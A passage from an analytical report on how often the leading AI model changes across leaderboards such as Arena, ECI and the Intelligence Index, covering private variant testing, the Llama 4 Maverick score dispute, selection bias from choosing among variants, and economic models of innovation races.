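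Safety measures make the scores harder to interpret even when a model is available. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. For Fable 5.1, older models produced about 4% of the output across the whole index. The scores therefore measure the mix of models that a customer receives, and the underlying model might score higher or lower without the filters.

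### Why Arena and Artificial Analysis disagreed in November 2026

In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Intelligence Index and seventh on Arena's text board, where Gemini 4 Carbon was first. Both rankings can be correct because they measure performance on different tasks.

Half of the Intelligence Index comes from office work and coding, and many of its tasks involve long sequences of steps. Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task at its highest setting. Arena visitors typically request much shorter tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the model was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Arena's votes fit that judgment, with Fable 5.2 at 1,503 points, close to the 1,507 that Opus 5.5 had in October.

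Arena's own boards support the same explanation, since Fable 5.2 led the board for agents and Carbon was only fourth there.

Presentation may account for part of the gap. Arena's visitors judge whole answers and often cannot check whether they are correct, whereas most of the Intelligence Index has tests or reference answers. Even within AA-Briefcase, analytical quality and presentation can rank models differently. In September, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on analytical quality by 2,025 to 1,980 but lost on presentation by 1,495 to 1,572. Arena's style control removes some of the effect of presentation, but it adjusts only for length and formatting.

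The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the ranks. Carbon led Fable 5.2 by about 24 points on Arena, which means winning roughly 53% of the votes between them. Several models scored within that range, so this small preference put Fable 5.2 six places lower.

The choice of leaderboard has a large effect on turnover. These are the changes between 24 April and 15 November 2026:

| Leaderboard | Changes of leading model | Changes of leading company | Leader on 15 November |
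|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 7 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| ECI | 3 or 4 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Arena (text) | 4 | 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |

The first row leaves out the September tie, and the ECI figure depends on whether Fable 5.1 led briefly before Astra. No single rate describes how often the lead in AI changed, because the leading model changed about every four weeks on the Intelligence Index and about every seven on Arena, although both ranked largely the same companies' models over the same period.

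The Intelligence Index is a reasonable choice for studying competition for business customers, and Arena for studying everyday chatbots. Combining boards inflates the count of lead changes. The three boards together had at least 14 changes in those 205 days, about one every two weeks, which is twice the rate on the busiest board.

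## Private test variants and the Llama 4 case

Labs can test unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names. Visitors vote on these private variants as they do on any other model, but only the lab learns the scores. A lab can test several variants and release the one that did best. The winner's score can be misleading because the variant may have been lucky, or may have qualities that voters like but that are of little use elsewhere. Most people outside the labs first heard of such testing in April 2025, when Meta advertised a high Arena score for a model that it had not released.

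### Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April and gave Maverick's Arena score as 1,417. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put Maverick second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The score came from a different version of Maverick than the one people could download. Meta's announcement attributed it to an "experimental chat version", and researchers who read the company's documentation found that Meta had optimised that version for conversation. Simon Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me", because he could not use the model that had received it.

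Part of the problem was visible on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted on 7 April that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when style control was switched on.

Two days after the release, LMArena wrote that Meta's "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised to please voters. According to the longer extract that Willison (2025) posted on 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the public version to the board and changed its policies. The Decoder found long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons in those battles.

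Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat version that also did well on Arena. The Verge wrote that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to software that still needed adjusting.

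By 12 April the public version of Maverick ranked 32nd on the board. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* noted that it was below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 30-place fall exaggerates the difference, since many models in that part of the board had nearly equal scores.

Other leaderboards also placed the public model well below second. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives it an ECI score of 132, which ranked 15th of 101 models at its release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then nearly ten months old, scored only two points lower.

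Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later confirmed the main criticism. On leaving the company, he told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds that, according to LeCun, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset" and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". In these reports, LeCun does not support the rumour about test questions. His admission concerns the choice of model for each benchmark, which Meta's documentation had already shown for Arena.

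Maverick never took first place, so it does not appear in any count of leaders. If the experimental version had scored slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro, the record would include a change of leader to a model that nobody could download.

A leaderboard can easily forbid a company from testing one model and releasing another, but the effect of choosing among many variants is harder to deal with. That effect would have raised Maverick's score even if Meta had released exactly the model it tested.

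### How choosing the highest score adds luck

A measured score is a model's true score plus an error that depends on which votes happened to come in. Suppose a lab tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,500 and a measured score with a confidence interval of ± 10 points. One variant may get 1,493, another 1,502 and a third 1,508. If the lab releases the variant with 1,508 points and Arena publishes that score, the model's published score is 8 points too high by chance. This bias arises even when every vote is honest, because the lab chose the variant after seeing the scores.

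The average size of this bias depends on the number of variants and on the standard error of each score. An interval of ± 10 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5.1. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the highest of several equally good variants exceeds its true score by these amounts on average:

| Variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain in points at ± 10 |
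|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.5 |

A lab with 27 equally good variants can therefore expect about 10 points from luck alone. In the last full week of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points and the models in joint third place by 15. Ten extra points would have put Argon first, but would not have been enough for a third-placed model.

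The gain rises quickly at first and then slowly, so a lab can get most of the benefit without testing dozens of variants. Going from one variant to three adds 4.3 points, while going from ten to 27 adds only 2.3.

More votes reduce the bias. Four times as many votes on each variant would halve the standard error, and therefore every figure in the last column.

Votes cast after the lab has made its choice are not biased in this way, because the lab could not have used them to choose the model. If Arena pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. For example, a model might score 10 points too high after 3,000 test votes, which is about the number that gives an interval of ±10. Its score would still be about 6 points too high after 2,000 new votes, but only about 1 point too high once it had 27,000 votes in all. Claude Fable 5 took about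 three months on the leaderboard to reach that total. The bias is therefore largest in a model's first days and weeks, when most new leaders take first place.

### Choosing the variant that voters prefer

Real variants usually differ in quality. Late in development, a lab usually has several candidate models that went through different final training and do well on different tasks. Some will please Arena's voters more than others, and testing helps the lab find out which.

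In that case, much of the gain is real, at least by Arena's standard. If the true scores of 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measurement again has an interval of ±10 points, the variant with the highest measured score will be about 22 points above the average. About 18 of those points reflect a real difference in what voters prefer, and fewer than 5 are luck. New votes after release will remove the luck but not the 18 points.

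During the May 2025 dispute over private testing, LMArena argued that its site helps companies identify their best models, "and that is a good thing". The claim is true if voters prefer a variant because it is more often correct or follows instructions better, but much less true if they prefer it because it is cheerful and flattering, which does not help it write a program or check a contract.

It is hard to tell from the votes whether people preferred the experimental Maverick for its style or for better answers. Style control removed some of its advantage but left it in fifth place. Because style control does not adjust for a friendly tone, the remaining preference may have reflected tone as well as better answers.

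Tuning a model for voters changes the ranking only if some labs do it more, or better, than others. A mathematical model by Raman and colleagues helps explain why. In it, each developer divides its investment among several abilities to maximize the number of comparisons it wins minus the cost. If all developers have the same technology and returns on investment diminish enough, there is an equilibrium in which they all invest in the same way and end up equally good, so their spending to please voters moves none of them up the ranking.

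That analysis concerns investment in a model's abilities, but similar reasoning applies to luck in choosing among finished variants. If every lab tests ten equally good variants, each gains about 8 points on average, and the expected gaps between labs stay the same. Raman and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Chen and colleagues on strategic post-training. Post-training is the stage in which a lab shapes how a trained model answers, and it is when a lab would produce a version like the experimental Maverick.

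### How many variants each company tested

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the only detailed public count of private variants. Its Cohere authors noticed in late 2024 that Arena seemed to show their open-weight model less often than proprietary ones. When they asked the organisers, they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private.

In their sample of random battles from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model consistently named the same company, they attributed it to that company. The results were very uneven:

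- Meta had 27 private variants on the main board in March alone, just before Llama 4. Another 16 on the board for models that interpret images brought its total to 43.
- Google had 10, shortly before it released Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models.
- Amazon was the only other company among the three heaviest users.
- Cohere had four, all of them part of the study's own experiments.
- Reka had one.
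- Academic labs had none.

These numbers are approximate because a model can misstate who made it and the sample may have missed some variants. The three months also included the preparations for Llama 4, so they probably covered Meta's busiest period and quieter periods for other companies. These errors probably do not change the finding that Meta tested far more variants than most companies, but the counts do not show how many each lab normally tests.

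The critics called the practice an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It argued that large labs submit more because they develop more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including those that interpret images, two to three times as many as for labs such as OpenAI and xAI.

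Both accounts can be right, because a service may be open to everyone and still benefit mainly those who know about it. LMArena promised that a future version of its policy would state explicitly that all companies may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was not entirely clear.

If Cohere's nine private tests were two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had, as LMArena said, those two companies had only about three to five each. Yet both have led Arena's text leaderboard, while Meta, with 43 variants, has not. Private testing can decide a close contest, but it did not make up for Meta's weaker model.

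### The simulations and the live test

In their main simulation, Singh and colleagues gave a family of variants an average true score of 1,200. They drew between one and 50 variants at random and kept the best, repeating this 100 times for each number of variants. Testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

LMArena objected that this number depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the critics had chosen this spread arbitrarily. The objection is sound. The best of ten variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. Two random variants would then differ by about 73 points on average. Some labs may have candidates that far apart, but the simulation is not evidence that they do.

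LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The table above gives almost exactly the same figure for 50 equally good variants at ± 10 points, so LMArena was measuring the effect of luck, whereas the 100 points in the simulation come from assumed differences in how much voters like the variants.

LMArena described its figure as minimal, and for most purposes it is. A gain of 11 points raises a model's share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to only about 51.6%. But Claude Fable 5's lead in September 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon's in November were both under 11 points, so a bias that hardly affects the overall ranking can still decide which model ranks first.

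A second simulation compared two families of models. Family A was slightly weaker on average, but its developer could test several variants privately and publish the best. Family B's developer submitted only one model. Family A ranked higher because its best variant beat a typical member of family B.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers used only two copies to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time.

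LMArena replied that the critics had left out the confidence intervals. It gave the scores as 1,069 (±27) and 1,054 (about ±20). With those intervals, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 17, so a gap at least that large would appear by chance in more than a third of such tests.

LMArena correctly concluded that the test showed only ordinary noise, but a lab exploits that noise when it publishes only the better of two scores. Choosing the higher score here would have placed the same model four or five positions higher. The effect would probably be smaller in a contest for first place, because the leading models usually have many more votes and therefore smaller intervals.

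The other live test used two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists in Cohere's own selection, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. If these scores were as uncertain as those of the identical copies, the 38-point gap would be about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably real. But the paper reports the extremes of the two models' scores, which may exaggerate the difference.

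This comparison is closer to what labs do. Cohere's internal tests had not clearly separated the two finalists, and the company could easily have used an Arena score to choose between them. It would then have released the version that Arena's visitors liked better, even if the other was just as good for its customers.

LMArena wrote in its reply that it was working with the critics to amend the disputed claims. The paper's abstract now attributes the gain from training on Arena data to ArenaHard and not to the live leaderboard, in line with one of LMArena's objections. The critics did not withdraw their central charge about private testing and the selective publication of scores. It was still the first finding in the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues prepared for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

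### Arena's rules on unreleased models

Before the dispute, LMArena could publish a newly released model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The first public score could therefore be based entirely on votes cast before release, including any lucky votes that helped the model get selected from the variants tested.

As a partial remedy, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. The rule that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 is broader. It marks the score of any model that a company first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until there are "enough fresh votes", but doesn't specify a number.

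Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A company may still test multiple variants if the site has capacity. Each variant gets its own code name and stays on the site until its score stabilises or the company withdraws it. Arena then gives the company the result privately and removes the variant. If a model is public, the company cannot stop the testing, and Arena always publishes the score.

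The policy lets Arena list a model based on votes from before its release, with the preliminary label as a warning, and has no provision for discarding those votes. New votes then gradually reduce the effect of luck on the model's score. Scoring released models only on new votes would eliminate this bias from the first day, but new models would take longer to appear on the leaderboard.

Arena has shown that it can apply such a rule. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards, including those for coding and search, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. Arena gave no reason, but the model had been unavailable for part of June, so Arena may have wanted to measure only the version that returned. It did not recalculate the model's score on the text board, where Fable 5 was first by about a point at the time.

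Another rule lets a company have a model listed shortly before its official release if it confirms in writing that the public will get an identical one. The company must then release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model is different, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version. Under this rule, the experimental Maverick would have lost its second place.

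Arena has also tightened some minor rules during 2026. The 30 April version let a company choose a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for a public model under test. The current version no longer mentions this option. It also requires models to be available worldwide, which makes it harder to take first place with a model that only a few customers can use.

These rules correct for luck slowly and deal with substitution fairly well. But they don't stop a company from testing 27 variants and releasing the one voters truly like best, because new votes would confirm that model's score.

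Singh and colleagues had asked Arena for stronger measures, which were to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, for example three. Arena has adopted neither. By the calculation above, a limit of three would cut the expected gain from luck from about 10 points to about 4 for a company that would otherwise test 27. Publishing every score would let readers see how many variants a company had tested and correct for that, though the company could still release its luckiest one.

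### False changes of leader

With private testing, a new model can take the lead by luck even if it is no better than the current leader. Suppose the leader has a true score of 1,505 and so many votes that its published score is accurate. A rival has a model with a true score of 1,500, measured with an interval of ± 10. With a single test, the rival has about a 16% chance of scoring above 1,505. The chance that at least one variant does so is 41% with three equally good variants, 83% with ten, and 99% with 27.

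The false lead would usually be short. As new votes came in, the rival's score would drift down towards 1,500, and the old leader would return to first place. The record would then show two changes of leader, both between companies, although the same model had been better throughout.

No one outside Arena and the labs can count how often this has happened, because the scores of unreleased variants are private, but the dates when models joined the board give some clues. GPT-5 joined on the day of its release, so its first score almost certainly relied on votes cast before then. It later lost first place to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is consistent with a lucky first score.

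It is not proof, however, because Arena's new filter against arbitrary voting or a change in the mix of prompts could have had the same effect. Gemini 3 Pro also joined the board on the day of its release, in November 2025, and stayed first for 80 days. GPT-6 Astra joined eight days after its release in 2026, which left time to collect new votes, and did not take the lead.

The 2026 leaders' scores suggest that luck has recently played only a small part. Scores that started 10 points too high should have fallen noticeably as votes accumulated, but Claude Opus 5.5 lost only 2 points in its first few weeks, Gemini 4 Argon lost 5 between mid-October and late November, and the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5 in seven months. These declines are within the margin of error, although even a bias of this size could have decided that summer's narrow leads.

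### Longer leads and faster replies

Private testing can also make a lead last longer, because a leader with a lucky score is harder to overtake. If its published score is 8 points too high, a rival that is truly 5 points better will probably enter in second place and take the lead only as new votes correct the leader's score.

Private testing lets a lab learn where a model variant would rank before deciding when to release it, rather than having to guess. If the variant would take first place, the lab can release it at once or hold it until a rival takes the lead. If it would come third, the lab can keep working on it.

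Singh and colleagues see signs of such a reserve in November 2024, when Google and OpenAI traded first place. They argue that a company is unlikely to take first place twice in about a week unless it is testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but Google may have planned both releases in advance.

How a lab uses the variants it holds in reserve affects turnover. If the lab releases one to win back first place from a rival, that adds a change of both model and company. If it releases a stronger variant just before the rival's launch, the rival may never lead, and the lab's lead lasts longer.

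### Which companies benefit

The companies with the most to gain have many candidate models and know how to use Arena's testing service. In early 2025 these were above all Meta, Google and Amazon. A company that tests ten equally good variants can expect to score about 8 points higher than a company that submits one, but less than 4 points higher than a company that tests three.

Private testing affects first place less than it might seem, because the companies competing for it can all afford to test several variants, so their advantages largely cancel out. Small companies and universities are at a greater disadvantage, but they usually rank far from the top, so private testing changes the middle of the leaderboard more than the top.

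Testing also gives companies data, because Arena shares conversations with those whose unreleased models take part, to help them improve the models. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts Cohere collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. Unlike a lucky score, what a lab learns from these prompts lasts after new votes arrive, and the lab can use it in its next model.

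A company can get a similar advantage by listing several versions publicly. Amazon, for example, added five experimental chat models to the text board between October 2025 and March 2026. With five equally good entries, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, or about 6 points if the margin of error is ± 10. The advantage shrinks as public entries collect more votes. Meanwhile, small random shifts in score can move first place between the company's own models, which adds self-successions to the count.

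## How much turnover would occur if no lab reacted to another

Labs release new models regularly, and newer models tend to be better, so first place would change even if every lab ignored its rivals. That turnover is a baseline for judging the counts on Arena, ECI and the Intelligence Index.

### Release rate and takeover probability

Turnover is the product of the release rate and the takeover probability, which is the share of new releases that take first place:

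turnover = release rate × takeover probability

mean lead length = 1 / turnover

Suppose four companies each release a model every 90 days, on schedules fixed in advance. A new model then appears every 22.5 days on average. If every release takes first place, the mean lead is 22.5 days. If half of them do, the mean lead is 45 days. That is close to the seven-week median on ECI, even though no company has reacted to another.

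Chance would make these leads vary in length. If releases come at equal intervals and each has an independent 50% chance of taking first place, half of the leads last 22.5 days and one in eight lasts at least 90. Chance alone could therefore explain a three-month lead like o1's. But for GPT-4 to lead for 352 days, 15 releases in a row would have had to fail to take first place, which has a probability of about 1 in 33,000. GPT-4 must have had fewer serious rivals, or a much bigger advantage, than in this example.

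Companies hold the lead longer than individual models do because a company sometimes replaces its own leading model. If the four companies are equally good and release in random order, a quarter of new leaders replace a model from the same company, so the mean company lead is 45 / 0.75, or 60 days. In strict rotation, a company can replace its own leading model only if the other three fail to take the lead in between. That happens in one change out of 15, so the mean company lead is 48 days.

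Real companies are not equally good. In the September ECI data, OpenAI produced 12 of the 17 new leaders from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic three and Google two. If leaders arrived in random order in those proportions, a company would replace its own model in about 54% of changes. This actually happened in eight of 17 changes, or 47%. OpenAI made most of the leading models, which is enough to explain why it often replaced its own.

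The release dates and scores in Epoch AI's July study give a rough estimate of the real takeover probability. The table counts releases that beat the same company's previous best score between 11 June 2025, the day after o3-pro's release, and 9 June 2026, the day of Claude Fable 5's release.

| Company | Releases that beat its previous best | Took first place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 0 |
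| Google | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 7 |

Serious releases came about every 24 days, and 47% of them took first place. Both figures are close to those in the four-company example, but the share that took first place varied widely between companies. All of OpenAI's serious releases took the lead. Anthropic improved on its own best model more often than OpenAI did but never led, or led only once if the September scores are used.

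The example shows only that labs on fixed schedules could have produced as many changes as ECI recorded. The match is not evidence that the labs ignored one another, because a hurried launch counts the same as a planned one.

### Pace, spread and noise

The takeover probability itself depends on how fast models improve and how much they differ. In a simple model, the average score of new releases rises by c points from one release to the next, and each release lands above or below that trend by a random amount. If the random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail, the long-run takeover probability is:

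takeover probability = 1 − e^(−c/b)

Here b measures the spread of scores around the trend, and the standard deviation is about 1.28b. A large c helps a new model beat its predecessors, while a large b makes it more likely that an exceptionally good earlier model is still ahead.

At ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, a release every 22.5 days gives a c of about 0.86. A standard deviation of 1.6 points then produces a takeover probability of one half. The other rows change one assumption at a time:

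| Assumption | Takeover probability | Mean lead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 45 days |
| Progress of 6 points a year | 26% | 88 days |
| Twice as many releases | 29% | 38 days |
| Half the spread | 75% | 30 days |
| Twice the spread | 29% | 77 days |

Six points a year is Epoch AI's estimate for models without reasoning training.

Doubling the number of releases has little effect on turnover. Each lab has half as much time to improve on its previous model, so each release is less likely to take first place. If labs responded to competition by releasing twice as often, the mean lead would shorten by only about a week, a change that could easily be missed in a count of leaders.

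Leads last longer when one company consistently makes better models. Suppose the four companies release in rotation and one company's models are 3 points better than the others' on average. Then 87% of its releases take first place, compared with about 22% of the other companies' releases, and the mean lead rises to 59 days. The better company leads about 70% of the time. OpenAI led on ECI 86% of the time, which suggests that its advantage was even larger or that its rivals released good models less often.

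Scoring noise can raise or lower turnover. A fixed error in each model's score lowers turnover because it widens the spread of scores, which makes a lucky leader harder to beat. An error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points would raise the total spread from 1.6 to 2.0 points and the mean lead from 45 to 53 days. Errors that change over time raise turnover when the top models are nearly tied, because first place can then change between releases, as it did in Arena's coding category in July 2026.

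### Crowding at the top

The best models on Arena have moved much closer together. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic's top model had 1,503 points in March 2026, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. The top four spanned 22 points, compared with about 97 in the previous year's edition. Under Arena's formula, a model with a 97-point lead would be expected to win about 64% of votes, and one with a 22-point lead about 53%.

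Raman and colleagues found the same crowding further down the leaderboard. They averaged the gaps over eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

Some of this shrinkage may come from the board's growth. With more entries, the 10th model is nearer the top even if the labs are as far apart as before, and one lab can fill several places with versions of the same model. The number of developers is better evidence. The number within 100 points of the leader rose by a factor of 2.4, but the number within 200 points rose by a factor of only 1.4. Growth alone would probably have raised both by similar factors, so developers do seem to have bunched near the top.

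Crowding raises turnover even if no lab knows what its rivals are doing. A lab that improves its model by 10 points takes first place if it was 5 points behind, but not if it was 40 points behind. Crowding also puts more labs within reach of the lead, so more of each year's releases have a chance of taking it.

Yet Arena had fewer changes of leader in 2026 than in either of the two years before. This is probably because the leading score also rose more slowly, by only about 28 points a year between February and late November. A new model's chance of taking first place depends on progress relative to the spread of scores, so it falls if progress slows by more than the gaps shrink, even on a crowded board.

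Crowding could result partly from rivalry. In the mathematical model by Raman and colleagues, with diminishing returns, the gaps between competing developers disappear in the long run if each improves enough in the areas where it lags. For example, a developer that closes 20% of its gap each period would reduce a 50-point gap to about 10 points in seven periods if the leader stood still. But laggards could also catch up without reacting to the leader, because early improvements are easier than later ones. Raman and colleagues do not claim to show which cause produced the crowding on Arena.

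### Leapfrogging and increasing dominance

Economists have studied whether rivals in a series of innovation races take turns in the lead or one pulls away. They call the first pattern leapfrogging or action-reaction, and the second increasing dominance. Either pattern can occur when every firm is responding to its rivals as well as it can.

In *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Reinganum describes a market in which the leader has a temporary monopoly until a more inventive challenger displaces it. The leader has less reason to innovate because it would partly be replacing its own profits. In the basic version of her model, it therefore invests less than each challenger, and with four equal firms it would win the next race less than a quarter of the time. In almost half of the changes at the top of ECI, the leading lab replaced its own model, so the AI record does not look like this kind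 of leapfrogging.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, showed how the outcome depends on competition for customers. Two firms bid for each new technology, and the winner moves ahead of the other. The firm that gains more from winning outbids its rival and pays just what the rival would have paid. The following invented profits show how this works in the last race of a series:

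| | Fierce competition | Mild competition |
|---|---|---|
| If the leader wins: leader's profit, laggard's profit | 9, 0 | 7, 2 |
| If the laggard wins: new leader's profit, old leader's profit | 6, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Most the leader would bid | 9 − 0 = 9 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Most the laggard would bid | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Winner and price | Leader pays 6 | Laggard pays 3 |

Under fierce competition, the firm in second place earns nothing, so the leader will pay a lot to avoid falling behind, and it stays in front. Under mild competition, the lead changes and the winner spends half as much as the leader does under fierce competition. A leaderboard would therefore show turnover only in the market with mild competition, where the race costs less.

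Vickers conjectured that the fierce case goes with competition on price and the mild one with competition on quantity. *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1987) models firms that compete on price with products of different quality, and finds conditions for both alternating leaders and lasting dominance. The type of competition alone therefore does not determine which pattern appears.

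*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) gives a more general rule. The gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff, which is their profits minus the cost of their efforts. If one dominant firm earns more than two close rivals do together, the gap tends to widen. The rule has exceptions because expectations about effort can reinforce themselves, so the laggard sometimes works harder than the leader even though every other influence favours the leader.

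Leaders can also pull away because they have more customers. In *Investment and market dominance*, Athey and Schmutzler (2001) point out that an improvement earns more for a firm that already sells more, which gives the leader a stronger reason to invest. The advantage can disappear if the leader runs out of easy improvements, if a radical innovation helps the laggard more, or if firms look far enough ahead. Any of these could apply to AI, so we can't predict from the theory whether the current leader will stay ahead.

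A laggard may be reacting to the leader even if its spending doesn't show it. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that have fixed research budgets and choose only which line of research to follow. A laggard that copies the leader's choice succeeds or fails along with it and so stays behind. It therefore tends to try something different, even if that is less promising, and on average falls further behind. The laggard is reacting strongly, but an observer could not tell this from its budget or the ranking. Cabral expects the best strategy to be more complicated when there are more than two competitors, as there are in AI.

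### Neck-and-neck rivals

Close rivals may still compete harder than distant ones. Vickers also analysed races with several stages, in which two firms worked hardest when they were level or nearly level, and both slowed down once one had a clear lead. This supports the idea that crowding puts pressure on labs, but that pressure may not produce more changes of leader.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, use a model in which a laggard must catch up with the leader before it can overtake. Competition is mild if two tied firms can split the profit that a sole leader would earn, and full if they compete that profit away. Full competition makes tied firms try harder to get ahead, and it discourages laggards because catching up would earn them little. Both effects reduce the time firms spend tied.

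The turnover results come from solving the paper's equations with a leader's profit of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1. Slow copying means that laggards catch up for free at a rate of 0.1, and fast copying means a rate of 1.

| Copying | Competition | Effort of each level firm | Changes of leading company per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Mild | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Slow | Full | 1.23 | 0.23 |
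| Fast | Mild | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Fast | Full | 0.69 | 0.31 |

When copying is slow, full competition raises the effort of level firms by half but reduces changes of leader by about 10%. When copying is fast, it increases both effort and changes of leader. The two mild cases have almost the same turnover, although level firms work more than twice as hard in one as in the other. How hard the firms are competing therefore can't be worked out from turnover alone.

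Aghion and colleagues tested the theory with pairs of people in a laboratory. In each period, one member could pay for a chance to move up a step, and a higher chance cost disproportionately more. As predicted, stronger competition led level players to invest more and laggards to invest less, especially when the game was likely to end soon. It also reduced the share of pairs that were level. The experiment supports the theory about incentives, but a two-person game omits much of what matters to an AI lab, such as investors, limited chips and several other rivals.

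### How long leaders last in other industries

Without a benchmark, it is hard to judge whether a lead is long or short. In *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, Sutton (2004) argues that economists had debated the question for years without one, so writers could disagree about whether 20 years in first place was a long time. He proposed a random walk as the benchmark, in which the gap between two firms is equally likely to grow or shrink regardless of its current size.

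Random walks produce longer leads than most people expect. If two equally good firms are level at the start of a 20-year period, the chance that neither overtakes the other in the last ten years is one half. A long lead is therefore weak evidence that the leader is better or is defending its position.

Sutton compared this benchmark with market shares in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries over about 23 years. Over one 15-year stretch, the nearest rival overtook the leader in 11 industries. The benchmark predicted 14.7, but the difference could be due to chance. A second test used 18 industries in which the top two firms had changed places at least once. If the firms were equal, they should have changed places again in the second half of the remaining time in nine of those industries, but they did so in only five. Leaders seem to have lasted somewhat longer than the benchmark predicts, although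 Sutton warns that the average may depend heavily on the choice of industries.

His case studies show more clearly that turnover and rivalry are different. Japanese margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, and rivals immediately copied any that succeeded, so market shares hardly moved. A list of market leaders would have shown almost no turnover, even though the firms reacted to each other all the time. Cash registers also changed quickly, from electromagnetic to electronic machines and then to computer networks, but in that market shares swung widely as successive firms gained a technical advantage.

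AI labs could behave like the margarine makers if each quickly matched its rivals' improvements. Competition would then keep the ranking stable. However, a leaderboard score differs from market share, and a lab that copies a rival's method may outscore that rival and take first place.

### Models that labs have not released

Leaderboards rank the models that labs submit or release, which may not be their best. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took first place on ECI during the 117 days between OpenAI's announcement of o3 and its release. If the announced version of o3 was as good as the released one, Google led the public ranking while OpenAI had the better model. Epoch AI's table also lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated 8 May 2026, as unreleased, without a score.

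Different release delays can make a lab that is behind appear to be ahead. Suppose two labs both improve by 14 ECI points a year, and the first is always 2 points ahead in internal tests. If the first lab holds each model for 90 days before release and the second releases at once, the first lab's public models are about 3.5 points behind its internal ones. The second lab then appears to be ahead by about 1.5 points.

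A change in delay can also create turnover. If the first lab cut its delay from 90 days to 30, its public scores would gain about 2.3 points on its rival's and it would take the lead, even though neither lab's research had changed. Most new leaders on ECI won by less than 3 points, so a delay of a couple of months could have determined who led in many of those cases. Labs test private variants on Arena, which is one sign that they hold reserves of unreleased models, but outsiders do not know how large those reserves are.

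A stable public leader can hide changes too, because two labs could overtake each other several times internally between one release and the next.

### What a reaction would look like

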